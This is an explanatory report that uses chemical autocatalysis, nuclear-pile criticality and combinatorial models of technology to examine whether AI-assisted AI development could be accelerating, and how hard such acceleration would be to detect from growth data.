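# Self-reinforcing technological progress: could AI development be speeding itself up without observers noticing?

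## What an autocatalytic loop is, and how the idea reached technology

In autocatalysis, the product of a process speeds up that process. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald introduced the word in 1890, and writers on technology later borrowed it for tools that help to make better tools. Since the middle of the twentieth century, most of the attention has gone to machines intelligent enough to help design more intelligent machines. Part of this is now ordinary practice. At Anthropic, a leading AI developer, an AI system writes most of the company's new code. People disagree about how much such help has sped up AI progress, and about whether anyone outside the companies could tell.

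### Catalysts that make themselves

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction and is still there at the end. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which standardises chemical terms, describes it in the entry *catalyst* as both a reactant and a product, and says it does not affect the reaction's overall energy change. So a catalyst changes how fast a reaction reaches its end point, but not where that end point is.

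Usually somebody has to add the catalyst. An autocatalytic reaction supplies its own. When water splits an ester, a common type of organic compound, one of the products is an acid, and acid speeds up the splitting of esters. Acid from the first molecules therefore hastens the breakdown of the rest. Chemists write the simplest scheme of this kind as

A + B → 2B

In a simple autocatalytic reaction, a molecule of A meets a molecule of B and turns into a second molecule of B. B forms at the rate *k* × *a* × *b*, where *a* and *b* are the concentrations of A and B and *k* is a constant. While A is still plentiful, doubling the amount of B makes B form twice as fast. The reaction therefore speeds up as B accumulates, until A begins to run short.

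With no B at all the rate is zero, so this reaction cannot start itself. In many real mixtures a little B also forms by a direct route, A → B, that needs no help, and the direct route can hide the autocatalytic one. Plasson, Brandenburg and colleagues (2011), in *Autocatalysis*, handle this by splitting the rate at which a substance forms into two parts:

rate = *k*(X) × *x*ⁿ + *f*(X)

Here *x* is the amount of the substance already present, *n* is a positive number, and X is the state of the whole mixture. The term with *x* in it represents the loop, and *f*(X) covers everything else that makes or destroys the substance. The mixture behaves autocatalytically only when the loop term is much larger than *f*(X). Otherwise Plasson and colleagues call the autocatalysis "potential", because the loop exists in the reaction network but an observer couldn't detect it from the output. In their example,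 A turns into B both directly and through a loop that requires A and B to meet. In a concentrated solution they meet often, and the amount of B follows the S-shaped curve typical of autocatalysis. In a dilute solution they seldom meet, so the direct route produces nearly all the B and the S shape disappears, although the chemistry is the same.

Plasson and colleagues complain that writers in economics and other fields outside chemistry first used "autocatalytic" as a careful analogy but later applied it to any positive feedback. Athenarium's *The motivating question* reports a well-known example from the geographer Jared Diamond, who calls early farming autocatalytic because more food meant more people and more people meant more food. This is a fair description of a loop, but it doesn't establish how strong the loop was or whether it made growth accelerate.

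### Loops that exist, loops that last, loops that accelerate

Someone who calls a technology self-reinforcing may be claiming that a feedback loop exists, that the loop sustains itself without outside input, or that it accelerates progress. Writers often don't distinguish these claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

A feedback loop exists wherever a system's output returns as an input. This depends on how the system is connected, so one can often check for a loop just by looking.

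Whether the loop sustains itself depends on its strength. Turing (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think, offers a useful analogy in the atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron fired into a pile that is too small causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is big enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds resemble the small pile, because an idea put into them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few minds are "supercritical" and turn one idea into a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too.

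Suppose each idea leads on average to *m* further ideas. If *m* is below 1, a single idea from outside eventually leads to 1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*) ideas, counting itself. The total is 2 at *m* = 0.5 and 10 at *m* = 0.9. A loop can therefore multiply the ideas people put into it tenfold and still die out once they stop adding new ones.

"Without outside input" can't be taken literally, because every physical loop needs some input. Living cells, for example, break down sugar by a process that Plasson and colleagues class as autocatalytic. The cell uses some molecules of ATP, its energy carrier, to start breaking down the sugar and gets more ATP back, but the process stops if the sugar runs out. Calling a loop self-sustaining therefore means that it no longer needs a particular input, which for AI is usually human research work.

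Acceleration is a separate claim from the other two, as a savings account shows. If you leave £1,000 in an account that pays 3% a year, the interest joins the balance and earns interest of its own. This is a feedback loop, and the balance grows without another deposit. It doubles in a little under 24 years, and each later doubling takes just as long because the rate stays at 3%. This is steady exponential growth. For the growth to accelerate, the interest rate would have to rise as the balance rose.

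Chemists would describe the account differently, which causes much confusion. They measure a reaction by how much product forms per second, and by that measure anything growing exponentially is already speeding up. IUPAC's entry *autocatalytic reaction* uses this sense when it notes that the rate often rises with time. People who study AI progress tend to count in doublings, so they see no acceleration when the doubling time is constant. From here on, acceleration means a rise in the rate of progress measured in doublings, the equivalent of a rising interest rate.

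An autocatalytic loop can stop speeding up a reaction even when all its steps are still in place. Plasson and colleagues analyze a cycle of four reactions in which B helps, through intermediate compounds, to make more B. If one particular step is much slower than the others, the overall rate depends only on how much A is left, so extra B no longer makes a difference to it.

### From ultraintelligent machines to Vinge's four routes

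According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Turing returned to the subject in 1951, when he thought it probable that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they had begun to think. In the same timeline, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, was the first to describe a mechanism, in 1959. Good named it the "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

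*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. It argues that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

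Good's argument supports two of the three claims. The premise about design implies that a loop would exist, and the definition implies that it would run without human researchers, since the machine outdoes them at everything. But Good didn't support the claim that progress would accelerate. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no reason to think that each better machine would be easy enough to design. If the difficulty of the next design rises as quickly as the designer's ability, the loop produces improvements at a steady pace, and if the difficulty rises faster, improvements come more and more slowly. Much of the later research on the subject is an attempt to measure how these two rates compare.

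Good's argument also doesn't cover machines that fall short of his definition, as every machine did in his day and for long afterward. A program that helps a human designer a little is not ultraintelligent, but it already closes a feedback loop. Good was wrong to think that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, though his guess that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks better now.

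The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a fellow mathematician, about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching some "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge narrowed the term in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought von Neumann had meant normal technical progress, and he reserved "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge argued for a speedup by analogy with natural selection, which solves problems by trying out solutions in the world. People can try them out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would open a comparable gap over people. The analogy gives a reason to expect acceleration but does not establish how much.

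Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that become superhumanly intelligent, the case Good had in mind
- large computer networks which, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity
- connections between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human brain

Vinge distinguished AI from intelligence amplification, which uses technology such as networks and interfaces to make human thinking more effective. Vinge thought amplification was very likely the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. The examples were ordinary for 1993: teams of people and programs entering chess tournaments, office networks that make a group more effective than its members, and the internet, where Vinge saw the fastest progress. Vinge suggested that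 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge wrote that intelligence amplification was going ahead "in most cases not even recognized for what it is by its developers". If better tools for finding and sharing information also speed up research into better tools, someone who sets out only to improve a search tool is part of a loop without having any reason to notice. (Some later writers conclude that the explosion began long ago.) In the notes for a later talk (Vinge 2011, in *The Technological Singularity*), he drops biology as a separate heading from the list, adds networks of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects, and puts the number of serious researchers on all the routes in the hundreds of thousands, many of them "not knowing participants in the enterprise".

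By 2000 the chemical term had reached general readers. In *Is Technology Moving Too Fast?*, an essay for *Time* magazine, Stewart Brand (2000) contrasted two kinds of technology. Telephones, cars, television and jet travel sped up for a while and then settled down. Brand argued that computers, biotechnology and nanotechnology would not settle down, because their products go straight into developing the next generation, as when engineers use new chips to design better chips. Brand called this "autocatalysis" and cited Moore's law as the evidence. But Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and a fixed doubling time means a constant growth rate, as in a savings account. Chips do help engineers design better chips, but for decades that loop accompanied growth at a fairly constant rate, and some of the growth came from ever larger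 spending on factories and engineers.

### How an AI model gets made, and where AI now helps

The AI models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This produces a base model, which writes fluently but is not very useful. Further adjustment, called post-training, turns it into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes one form of post-training that has mattered a great deal for mathematics and programming. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training then strengthens the patterns of text that led to correct answers.

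AI development has four inputs. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. Methods are the designs and training recipes, together with the code that carries them out. Data includes ordinary text and the practice problems used in post-training. The fourth input is the researchers and engineers who decide what to try, build it, test it in small experiments, and choose which ideas go into the next large, expensive training run. When a model improves because of better methods and data rather than more compute, people in the field call this software progress.

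AI can now enter at several of these points, most clearly in writing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production software, up from a low single-digit percentage in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Models can also write practice problems, grade answers and help engineers get more out of the same chips. Research judgement has been harder to hand over to AI. Salvaggio describes a test from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents tackled questions from researchers' own unpublished papers, and those researchers graded the attempts. The agents could set up experiments, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly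 failed. Models change a lot in a few months, so that result may not hold for long.

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". This report uses a broader definition, which covers any AI that improves AI where the improved version is better at making the next improvement. It includes loops in which people still take part, because those can accelerate too.

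Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. One reasonable answer from chemistry is that it refers to a whole set. In what Plasson and colleagues call collective autocatalysis, each compound speeds up the formation of another rather than its own, and the set makes more of itself. AI development looks similar. Claude helps engineers, who use its code and a great many chips to produce the next Claude, rather than rewriting itself. Anthropic therefore has a feedback loop, but not a self-sustaining one, since it would stop if the people left or the chips and money ran out. It is much harder to settle whether the loop has made progress accelerate.

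If such a loop were already speeding up AI development, it could be hard to notice. AI would be improving anyway, because companies keep buying more compute and hiring more researchers, and this background growth can hide the loop's contribution. Plasson and colleagues found the same difficulty in the dilute solution. The evidence also reaches different people at different times. A laboratory's staff often work with an internal model months before the public can try it, and some internal models are never released. Even the staff may misread what they have. In 1993, Vinge thought that the decisive event might surprise the researchers who caused it, who would believe they were "just tweaking some parameters". By 2011, Vinge was more hopeful and called the run-up "something we can track".

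## Why an accelerating loop can look slow at first

An autocatalytic process starts slowly because its speed depends on its own output, and at first there is little output. The feedback can be fully active for much of the process and still produce too little for anyone to notice. Chemists call this early stage the induction period. If AI development contained such a loop, a few years of little visible progress would not rule it out, but they would not be evidence for it either, because many processes that never lead to runaway growth start just as slowly.

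### The S-shaped curve

In the reaction A + B → 2B, every molecule of A that disappears turns into a molecule of B, so the total never changes. Arcadia, Dombroski and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging autocatalytic reactions for chemical domain image classification*, use this fact to get rid of one of the two unknowns. Let *x* be the share of the mixture that is already B, which leaves 1 − *x* for A. The rate *k* × *a* × *b* then becomes

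d*x*/d*t* = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

The left-hand side is the speed at which B's share rises, and *r* is *k* times the total concentration. The equation is easier to solve for the ratio of B to A, *y* = *x*/(1 − *x*). Calculus gives d*y*/d*t* = (d*x*/d*t*)/(1 − *x*)², and putting in the rate above leaves d*y*/d*t* = *r* × *y*. So the ratio grows exponentially from beginning to end:

*y* = *y*₀ × *e*ʳᵗ

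Here *y*₀ is the starting ratio and *e* is about 2.718. Converting the ratio back into a share with *x* = *y*/(1 + *y*) gives the S-shaped curve.

Suppose B starts at 0.1% of the mixture and *r* is 1 per unit of time. The ratio of B to A is then 1 to 999. For B to reach 10%, the ratio has to rise 111-fold, to 1 to 9, which takes 4.7 units of time. For B to reach 90%, the ratio has to rise to 9 to 1, which takes 9.1 units from the start. More than half of the time B takes to reach 90% therefore passes before it reaches 10%.

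Kaur and Barham (2025), in *Shedding Light on Synthetic Autocatalysis*, divide the curve into induction, acceleration and saturation phases, based on how much product forms per second. The proportional growth rate of B, *r* × (1 − *x*), is highest at the start and falls from then on. B doubles about every 0.7 time units during the induction phase, but most of the six or seven doublings that take it from 0.1% to 10% look flat on a chart scaled to the finished reaction. The simplest autocatalytic reaction therefore never accelerates in the stricter sense of a shortening doubling time, although its curve seems to take off suddenly.

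The length of the wait depends on how much B there is at the start. Arcadia and colleagues give the moment of fastest growth as the natural logarithm of the starting ratio of A to B, divided by *r*, so starting with a tenth as much B delays the take-off by only 2.3 units in the example above. They found this delay regular enough to use for computation. They encoded a picture of a starfish as droplets of catalyst, mixed the droplets into a separate pool for each of five animals, and timed the reactions. The starfish pool finished first, 6.5 minutes ahead of the kangaroo pool, and the finishing times differed from the predicted ones by 2% on average. This team could predict the induction period because they had measured the reaction's speed and the starting amount of catalyst, but nobody has comparable figures for AI development.

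### Steady growth and growth that speeds up

Two equations show how steady growth differs from accelerating growth. Both start from *x* = 1:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*

d*x*/d*t* = *x*²

The first equation describes the savings account, with a growth rate fixed at 1, and its solution is *x* = *e*ᵗ. In the second equation the growth rate is *x* itself, so it doubles whenever *x* doubles, and the solution is *x* = 1/(1 − *t*). The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, and *x* becomes infinite at *t* = 1. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then, but it can hold for quite a while first.

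The table adds a third process, which starts out like the exponential but levels off at 10.

| Time | Levels off at 10 | Steady exponential | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.15 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 6.91 | 20.1 | – |

At *t* = 0.2 the exponential and the accelerating process differ by a little over 2%. If each measurement is off by about 3%, an observer can't distinguish them with a single reading.

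Real observers have a harder task, because they must estimate both the starting level and the growth rate from the same data. An exponential that also starts at 1, but has a growth rate of 1.12, stays within about 0.7% of the accelerating curve until *t* = 0.2. Extra measurements help because their errors partly cancel. But with errors of 3%, it would take about a thousand evenly spaced measurements to detect the departure from exponential growth by *t* = 0.2 at the usual statistical threshold. By *t* = 0.5, about a dozen would be enough, but half the time to the blow-up would already have passed.

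Squaring *x* is a strong assumption. If the growth rate rises only slightly with the level, as in d*x*/d*t* = *x*¹·¹, the blow-up comes at *t* = 10 instead of *t* = 1. A dozen measurements with errors of 3% would be enough to detect the rise in the growth rate at around *t* = 2, when the quantity has already grown about ninefold. Weaker acceleration therefore takes longer to detect but leaves much more time between detection and the blow-up.

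The accelerating part of a loop can also be almost absent at first. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) models a collection in which any item, or any combination of items, can produce a new one. Its worked example starts with ten items. Each single item produces a new one at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, each pair at a rate of 0.0001, and the rate falls another hundredfold with each item added to the combination. On average the collection becomes infinite after 242 units. The paper's formula implies that it takes about 195 of those units to grow from ten items to a hundred, and only 47 to grow from a hundred to infinity.

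At the start of this example, combinations account for only about 4% of the new items. The rest come from single items, which alone would produce ordinary exponential growth with no explosion. An observer would have to notice that 4% to tell the two processes apart. Even someone who knew every number in the model could not predict exactly when the explosion would happen, because chance moves it by about 12 time units in either direction.

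### The first nuclear pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the history of the first nuclear reactor to argue that a very small step can qualitatively change how a loop behaves. His post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. Each new layer raised *k* because a smaller share of the neutrons escaped from a larger pile.

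On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, the team began to pull out the last control rod, a strip of wood covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. Each time they moved the rod, the neutron count rose for a few minutes and then levelled off. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, because the factor *k* had reached 1.0006, and Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes.

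When *k* is below 1, a pile multiplies the stray neutrons that uranium gives off by 1/(1 − *k*), as in Turing's analogy. At *k* = 0.99 the neutron level settles at 100 times the level from the stray neutrons alone, and at 0.9994 it settles at nearly 1,700 times. Raising *k* from 0.9994 to 1.0006 changes it by only about a tenth of one per cent, but at 1.0006 the neutron level never settles. Someone who had watched only the pen on the chart would have seen one rise after another flatten out, and might well have expected the next to do the same.

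The chart is even less helpful near the threshold. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), Fermi reports that the pile took a long time to settle when *k* was just below 1, and that the neutron level rose slowly when *k* was just above 1. With a control strip one centimetre from the critical position, the pile needed about four hours to respond fully. For part of that time, a pile approaching a plateau would have looked much like one starting to run away.

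The speed of a runaway depends on both *k* and how long each round of the loop takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, says that about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when fragments of the split atoms break down further. The Chicago pile needed these late neutrons to get *k* above 1, so the reaction could grow only at their pace. Yudkowsky gives a doubling time of two minutes, while Fermi's report gives roughly one minute with all the cadmium out. Had *k* been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the margin between the slow and fast regimes at about 0.65%.

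Fermi was not surprised, because he tracked a figure derived from the neutron level rather than the level itself. As his team built the pile, they regularly measured the neutron intensity at its centre and divided the square of the pile's effective radius by that intensity. If each splitting had caused exactly one more in an endlessly large pile of the same material, this figure would have stayed constant from layer to layer. Instead, it fell from 390 at layer 15 to 178 at layer 33 and 9.5 at layer 54, on course to reach zero at about layer 56. The neutron level rose sharply over the same layers, but the team could use the falling figure to estimate how many layers remained before the pile became critical. They also kept cadmium strips in the pile as they approached the critical layer.

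The story shows that a smooth change in a loop's strength can abruptly change the loop's behavior, but not that AI development has such a threshold or is near one. A reader commenting on the 2008 post also objected that Fermi had a tested theory and a precise forecast, while Yudkowsky was using the story to urge distrust of somebody else's forecast without a comparable theory of his own. Yudkowsky concedes part of this. He notes in the post that a researcher can't make the same discovery twice, so self-improving AI would not grow as smoothly as the reaction in a uranium pile, and he writes in his 2013 report that he intends no argument by analogy. In the report, he treats *k* well below 1, slightly above 1 and far above 1 as all possible for AI. Even in the real pile, the reaction grew at a steady exponential rate once past the threshold and did not accelerate in the stricter sense.

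### What a slow start is evidence for

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. A runaway loop, a steady exponential trend and a process that is about to level off all start slowly, so slow progress up to now is not evidence for or against a runaway. Someone who thought a runaway had a one-in-ten chance before learning of the slow progress should still think so afterwards.

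A long record of slow growth rules out some loops. If a quantity follows d*x*/d*t* = *c* × *x*², the time left before *x* becomes infinite is 1 divided by the current growth rate, or about 33 years at 3% a year. A century of steady 3% growth is therefore incompatible with that loop, though not with one that accelerates more weakly or started later.

When the data are inconclusive, people fall back on what they already thought likely. In a 2008 post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson observes that bursts in which tools improve one another usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. This is a good reason to start out sceptical of any particular loop. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* answers a cruder version of the argument, that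 every such process hits a limit, by pointing out that the limit need not be low. Even a real limit barely shows in the early data. On an S-curve, the growth rate has fallen by only 1% when a process has covered 1% of the distance to its limit, and by 10% when it has covered 10%.

This difficulty came up in a dispute over AI measurements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR concluded that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. On their curve, growth passed its steepest point in June 2025.

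Ge and colleagues also fitted a more complex model, in which an AI system's basic abilities and its training in step-by-step reasoning each follow an S-curve, and the two are multiplied together. They proved that a product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time. The growth rate falls as each component matures, and the product levels off once the last one has matured, unless a new breakthrough starts another curve. This model and METR's exponential gave similar projections up to about July 2026 and different ones after that. They accept that the data alone cannot rule out either model.

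Later data settled part of the dispute. An S-curve is steepest at half its final height, so the simple version implied that time horizons would never exceed twice their June 2025 level. METR kept adding models to its chart until May 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). By then time horizons had passed that limit and were still growing exponentially. This counts against the simple S-curve, but not against a higher ceiling or the more elaborate model, whose projection had not yet diverged from METR's.

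Steady exponential growth in AI ability is hard to tell from accelerating growth because ability has no natural unit, and the answer can depend on the unit chosen. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty barely rose with length among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an AI's underlying ability rose at a constant pace, its progress measured by task length would be fast through the easy range and then seem to slow down.

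Given a sensible unit, the growth rate is more useful to plot than the level. The growth rate stays constant in a steady exponential, rises in an accelerating process, and falls in one that is levelling off. Seeing a change requires a long enough record from before it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that one of its benchmarks had only about a year of results from before reasoning models arrived, too little to detect a break in the trend reliably.

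How soon observers could detect the acceleration depends on the size of the measurement errors and the strength of the loop. If a quantity has been doubling every seven months, the pace that METR first reported for time horizons, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its level from now on, the blow-up would be ten months away. With a dozen or so measurements, observers could detect the bend after about five months if the errors were 3%, or about nine months if they were 30%. With the weaker loop, *x*¹·¹, the blow-up would be more than eight years away, and observers could detect the bend with the same number of measurements after less than two years if the errors were small, or about four years if they were large.

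A change in the growth rate still isn't enough to identify its cause, which could be a jump in spending on compute rather than a self-reinforcing loop. Chemists have the same problem with S-curves. Kaur and Barham warn that a reaction can follow an S-curve without autocatalysis if it passes through an intermediate compound that builds up and delays the product. In *Role of Interfacial Processes in Accelerated Reactions in Nano- and Microdroplets*, a study of chemistry in tiny droplets, the exchange of a substance between droplet and air is enough to produce the same curve.

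So chemists add increasing amounts of the product at the start and check whether the induction period shrinks and the reaction starts faster. Kaur and Barham call this the unequivocal test. Their example is the formose reaction, known since 1861, which slowly turns formaldehyde into sugars. Nearly a century later, Ronald Breslow added one of its products at the start, and the slow start disappeared. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to give some research teams a better model than others and compare how quickly each team improves the next one. Fermi's approach was to measure the strength of the loop rather than its output. Its counterpart in AI is to measure the returns to research, which are how much better software gets for each doubling of research input.

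## Technologies that help to make other technologies

In the chemical reaction A + B → 2B, substance B makes more of itself. A lathe can similarly cut parts for another lathe, but most tools help to make something different, so a self-reinforcing loop in technology usually runs through several tools. Researchers have borrowed one kind of model from chemistry to check whether a collection of technologies supports itself, and have built another to count how many new technologies people can make by combining old ones.

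### Sets that supply their own helpers

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, proposed the idea of an autocatalytic set in 1971, and researchers into the origin of life took it up. Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, gives the standard definition. It starts from some basic supplies, which the surroundings provide, and a list of processes that turn inputs into products. A group of these processes is an autocatalytic set if it meets two conditions:

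- every process has at least one helper (a catalyst) that is a basic supply or that the group can make from the supplies
- every input is a basic supply or something the group can make from the supplies

Suppose a village has ore, charcoal, wood and leather as its basic supplies, and three technologies:

| Technology | Inputs | Product | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelting | ore, charcoal | iron | bellows |
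| Forging | iron, wood | knives | bellows |
| Leatherwork | wood, leather | bellows | knives |

Bellows make the fires hotter, and knives cut the leather for the bellows. Each technology has a helper that the village makes, and all the inputs trace back to the four supplies, so the three form an autocatalytic set. Glassblowing would not belong to the set if nobody in the village made blowpipes. Hordijk's algorithm finds these sets by deleting every process that lacks a helper or an input, working out what the remaining processes can still make, and repeating until no more processes need deleting.

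At the start, the village has neither knives nor bellows, and each is used to make the other. Hordijk points out that a catalyst mainly speeds up a process, which can also happen slowly without one. So someone has to cut the leather for the first bellows with a sharp stone. Until then, the set is possible but does not yet exist. This delay differs from an induction period, in which the loop is already running but has little output.

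A set that supports itself does not necessarily grow. In this theory, according to *An evolutionary process without variation and selection* (2024), a catalyst lets a process go ahead but need not increase the amount of product or speed up production. Another branch of chemistry uses a stricter test, under which a network must be able to increase the amounts of all its members at once. Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis*, proved that, under mild conditions, any autocatalytic set that needs an unaided first step contains a part that passes this test. The village can therefore end up with more knives and more bellows. The proof doesn't give a speed, though, and the growth could be as steady as a savings account's.

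Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2012), in *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets*, suggested that a whole economy might be an autocatalytic set, with hammers, conveyor belts and factory machines as the catalysts. They called the idea "rather speculative".

### Counting combinations

The definition of an autocatalytic set covers technologies that already exist. To model the arrival of new ones, Kauffman used the "adjacent possible", his name for everything that is one step away from what exists now. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned the idea into an equation and used it to explain the Industrial Revolution. People in the field call it the TAP equation, after the theory of the adjacent possible. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it in this form:

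*M*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *μ*) × *M*ₜ + *α*₂ × C(*M*ₜ, 2) + *α*₃ × C(*M*ₜ, 3) + …

*M*ₜ is the number of different items at step *t*, and *μ* is the share of items that drop out of use at each step. C(*M*ₜ, 2) is the number of possible pairs of existing items, C(*M*ₜ, 3) is the number of triples, and so on up to the combination of all items. Each *α* is the share of combinations of a given size that yield a new item. The values of *α* usually fall as the combinations get larger, because ten things are harder to combine usefully than two. Some versions add a term for new items made by modifying a single old one.

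If every combination produces a new item and no item drops out, two items become three by adding their one possible pair. Three items have three pairs and one triple, which brings the total to seven. The next step gives 127, and the one after that about 10³⁸.

A less generous setting shows the flat stretch. Suppose one combination in ten works, whatever its size. The number of combinations of two or more items is 2ᴹ − *M* − 1, so the first step adds a tenth of an item to the original two. (Fractions of an item make sense as averages.)

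| Step | Items | Growth over the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.22 | 6% |
| 4 | 2.54 | 9% |
| 6 | 3.07 | 14% |
| 8 | 4.19 | 31% |
| 9 | 5.50 | 70% |
| 10 | 9.38 | about 700% |
| 11 | 74.8 | – |
| 12 | about 3 × 10²¹ | – |

The number of items takes almost eight steps to double, rises about 18-fold over the next three, and then becomes absurdly large. The same rule applies at every step, so growth can take off suddenly without a sudden change in what causes it.

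Cortês and colleagues conclude that the curve shows no sign of the coming explosion and that its timing is "essentially impossible to predict". This is too strong for the example above. By step 6 the number of items has risen by only half, but the growth rate has nearly tripled, and someone with accurate counts would notice the change. Their conclusion fits another version of the equation much better. In that version, each item has a 1% chance per step of leading to an improved item, and each combination has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a new one. The total grows by an almost perfectly steady 1% a step until about step 210, when there are about 17 items and combinations start to produce more new items than improvements do. About fifty steps earlier, combinations produce only 1% of the new items.

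### Putting the two models together

In *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, Hordijk and Kauffman (2022) added helpers to a version of the combination model to see whether autocatalytic sets would form. Each simulation began with ten goods and combined up to four at a time until there were at least 1,000. The program picked helpers at random, giving every good the same small probability of helping to make any particular good. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of 16 values of this probability.

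At probabilities below 0.003, the simulations never produced an autocatalytic set, and above 0.006 they almost always did. At 0.0044, about half of them did. Each simulation ended with roughly 1,250 goods, so at that probability a typical good helped to make five or six others.

When a set did form, it usually included nearly all the goods at once. In one simulation with a probability of 0.01, the first set appeared at step 190 and already included 337 of the 405 goods. Six steps later, it included virtually all of the 1,144 goods that then existed. Hordijk and Kauffman also removed production processes one at a time to see how much of the set remained. Most removals shrank the set only a little, but a few left almost nothing.

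Hordijk and Kauffman seem to overstate their results when they say that these "strongly support" the view of the economy as an autocatalytic set. Every good in the simulation descends from the original ten, so the condition on inputs holds automatically. Whether the condition on helpers holds depends on a probability that they chose rather than measured in a real economy.

The helpers also have no effect on how fast new goods appear in the simulation, because the number of new goods at each step depends only on how many goods exist. A network of technologies may well become self-supporting quite abruptly once it is large enough, but this model gives no reason to think that growth would then speed up.

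### Loops in the patent record

*Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) looks for loops in a database of more than fifty million patent applications, matched to about 500,000 firms in more than 3,000 regions of 39 countries. The patent classification it uses divides technology into 121 classes.

For each year from 1980 to 2011, they worked out which regions specialised in which classes. A region specialised in a class if that class made up a larger share of the region's patents than of the world's. They then drew a link from one class to another if regions that specialised in the first tended to specialise in the second a year later.

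Links like this can arise by chance, for example when a few advanced regions are active in many of the same difficult fields without one field helping another. Napolitano and colleagues generated 1,000 random versions of the data for each pair of years, preserving on average the number of classes per region and the number of regions per class. They kept only the links that stood out against the random versions, using a method that aims to limit false links to about 5% of the total.

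Their definition of an autocatalytic set is looser than Hordijk's because it ignores inputs. A group of classes qualifies if each class receives a link from within the group. The core consists of classes on closed loops, and the periphery consists of classes that the core feeds but that don't feed back into it.

A simple model shows why loops should matter. Suppose activity in each class rises at a rate equal to the total activity in the classes that feed it. If one class feeds another and gets nothing back, activity in the receiving class rises in a straight line. If two classes feed each other, both grow exponentially, at a rate of 1 in the model's units. If three classes all feed one another, the rate is 2. The exponential rate is constant while the links are fixed, so it keeps rising only if new links keep forming.

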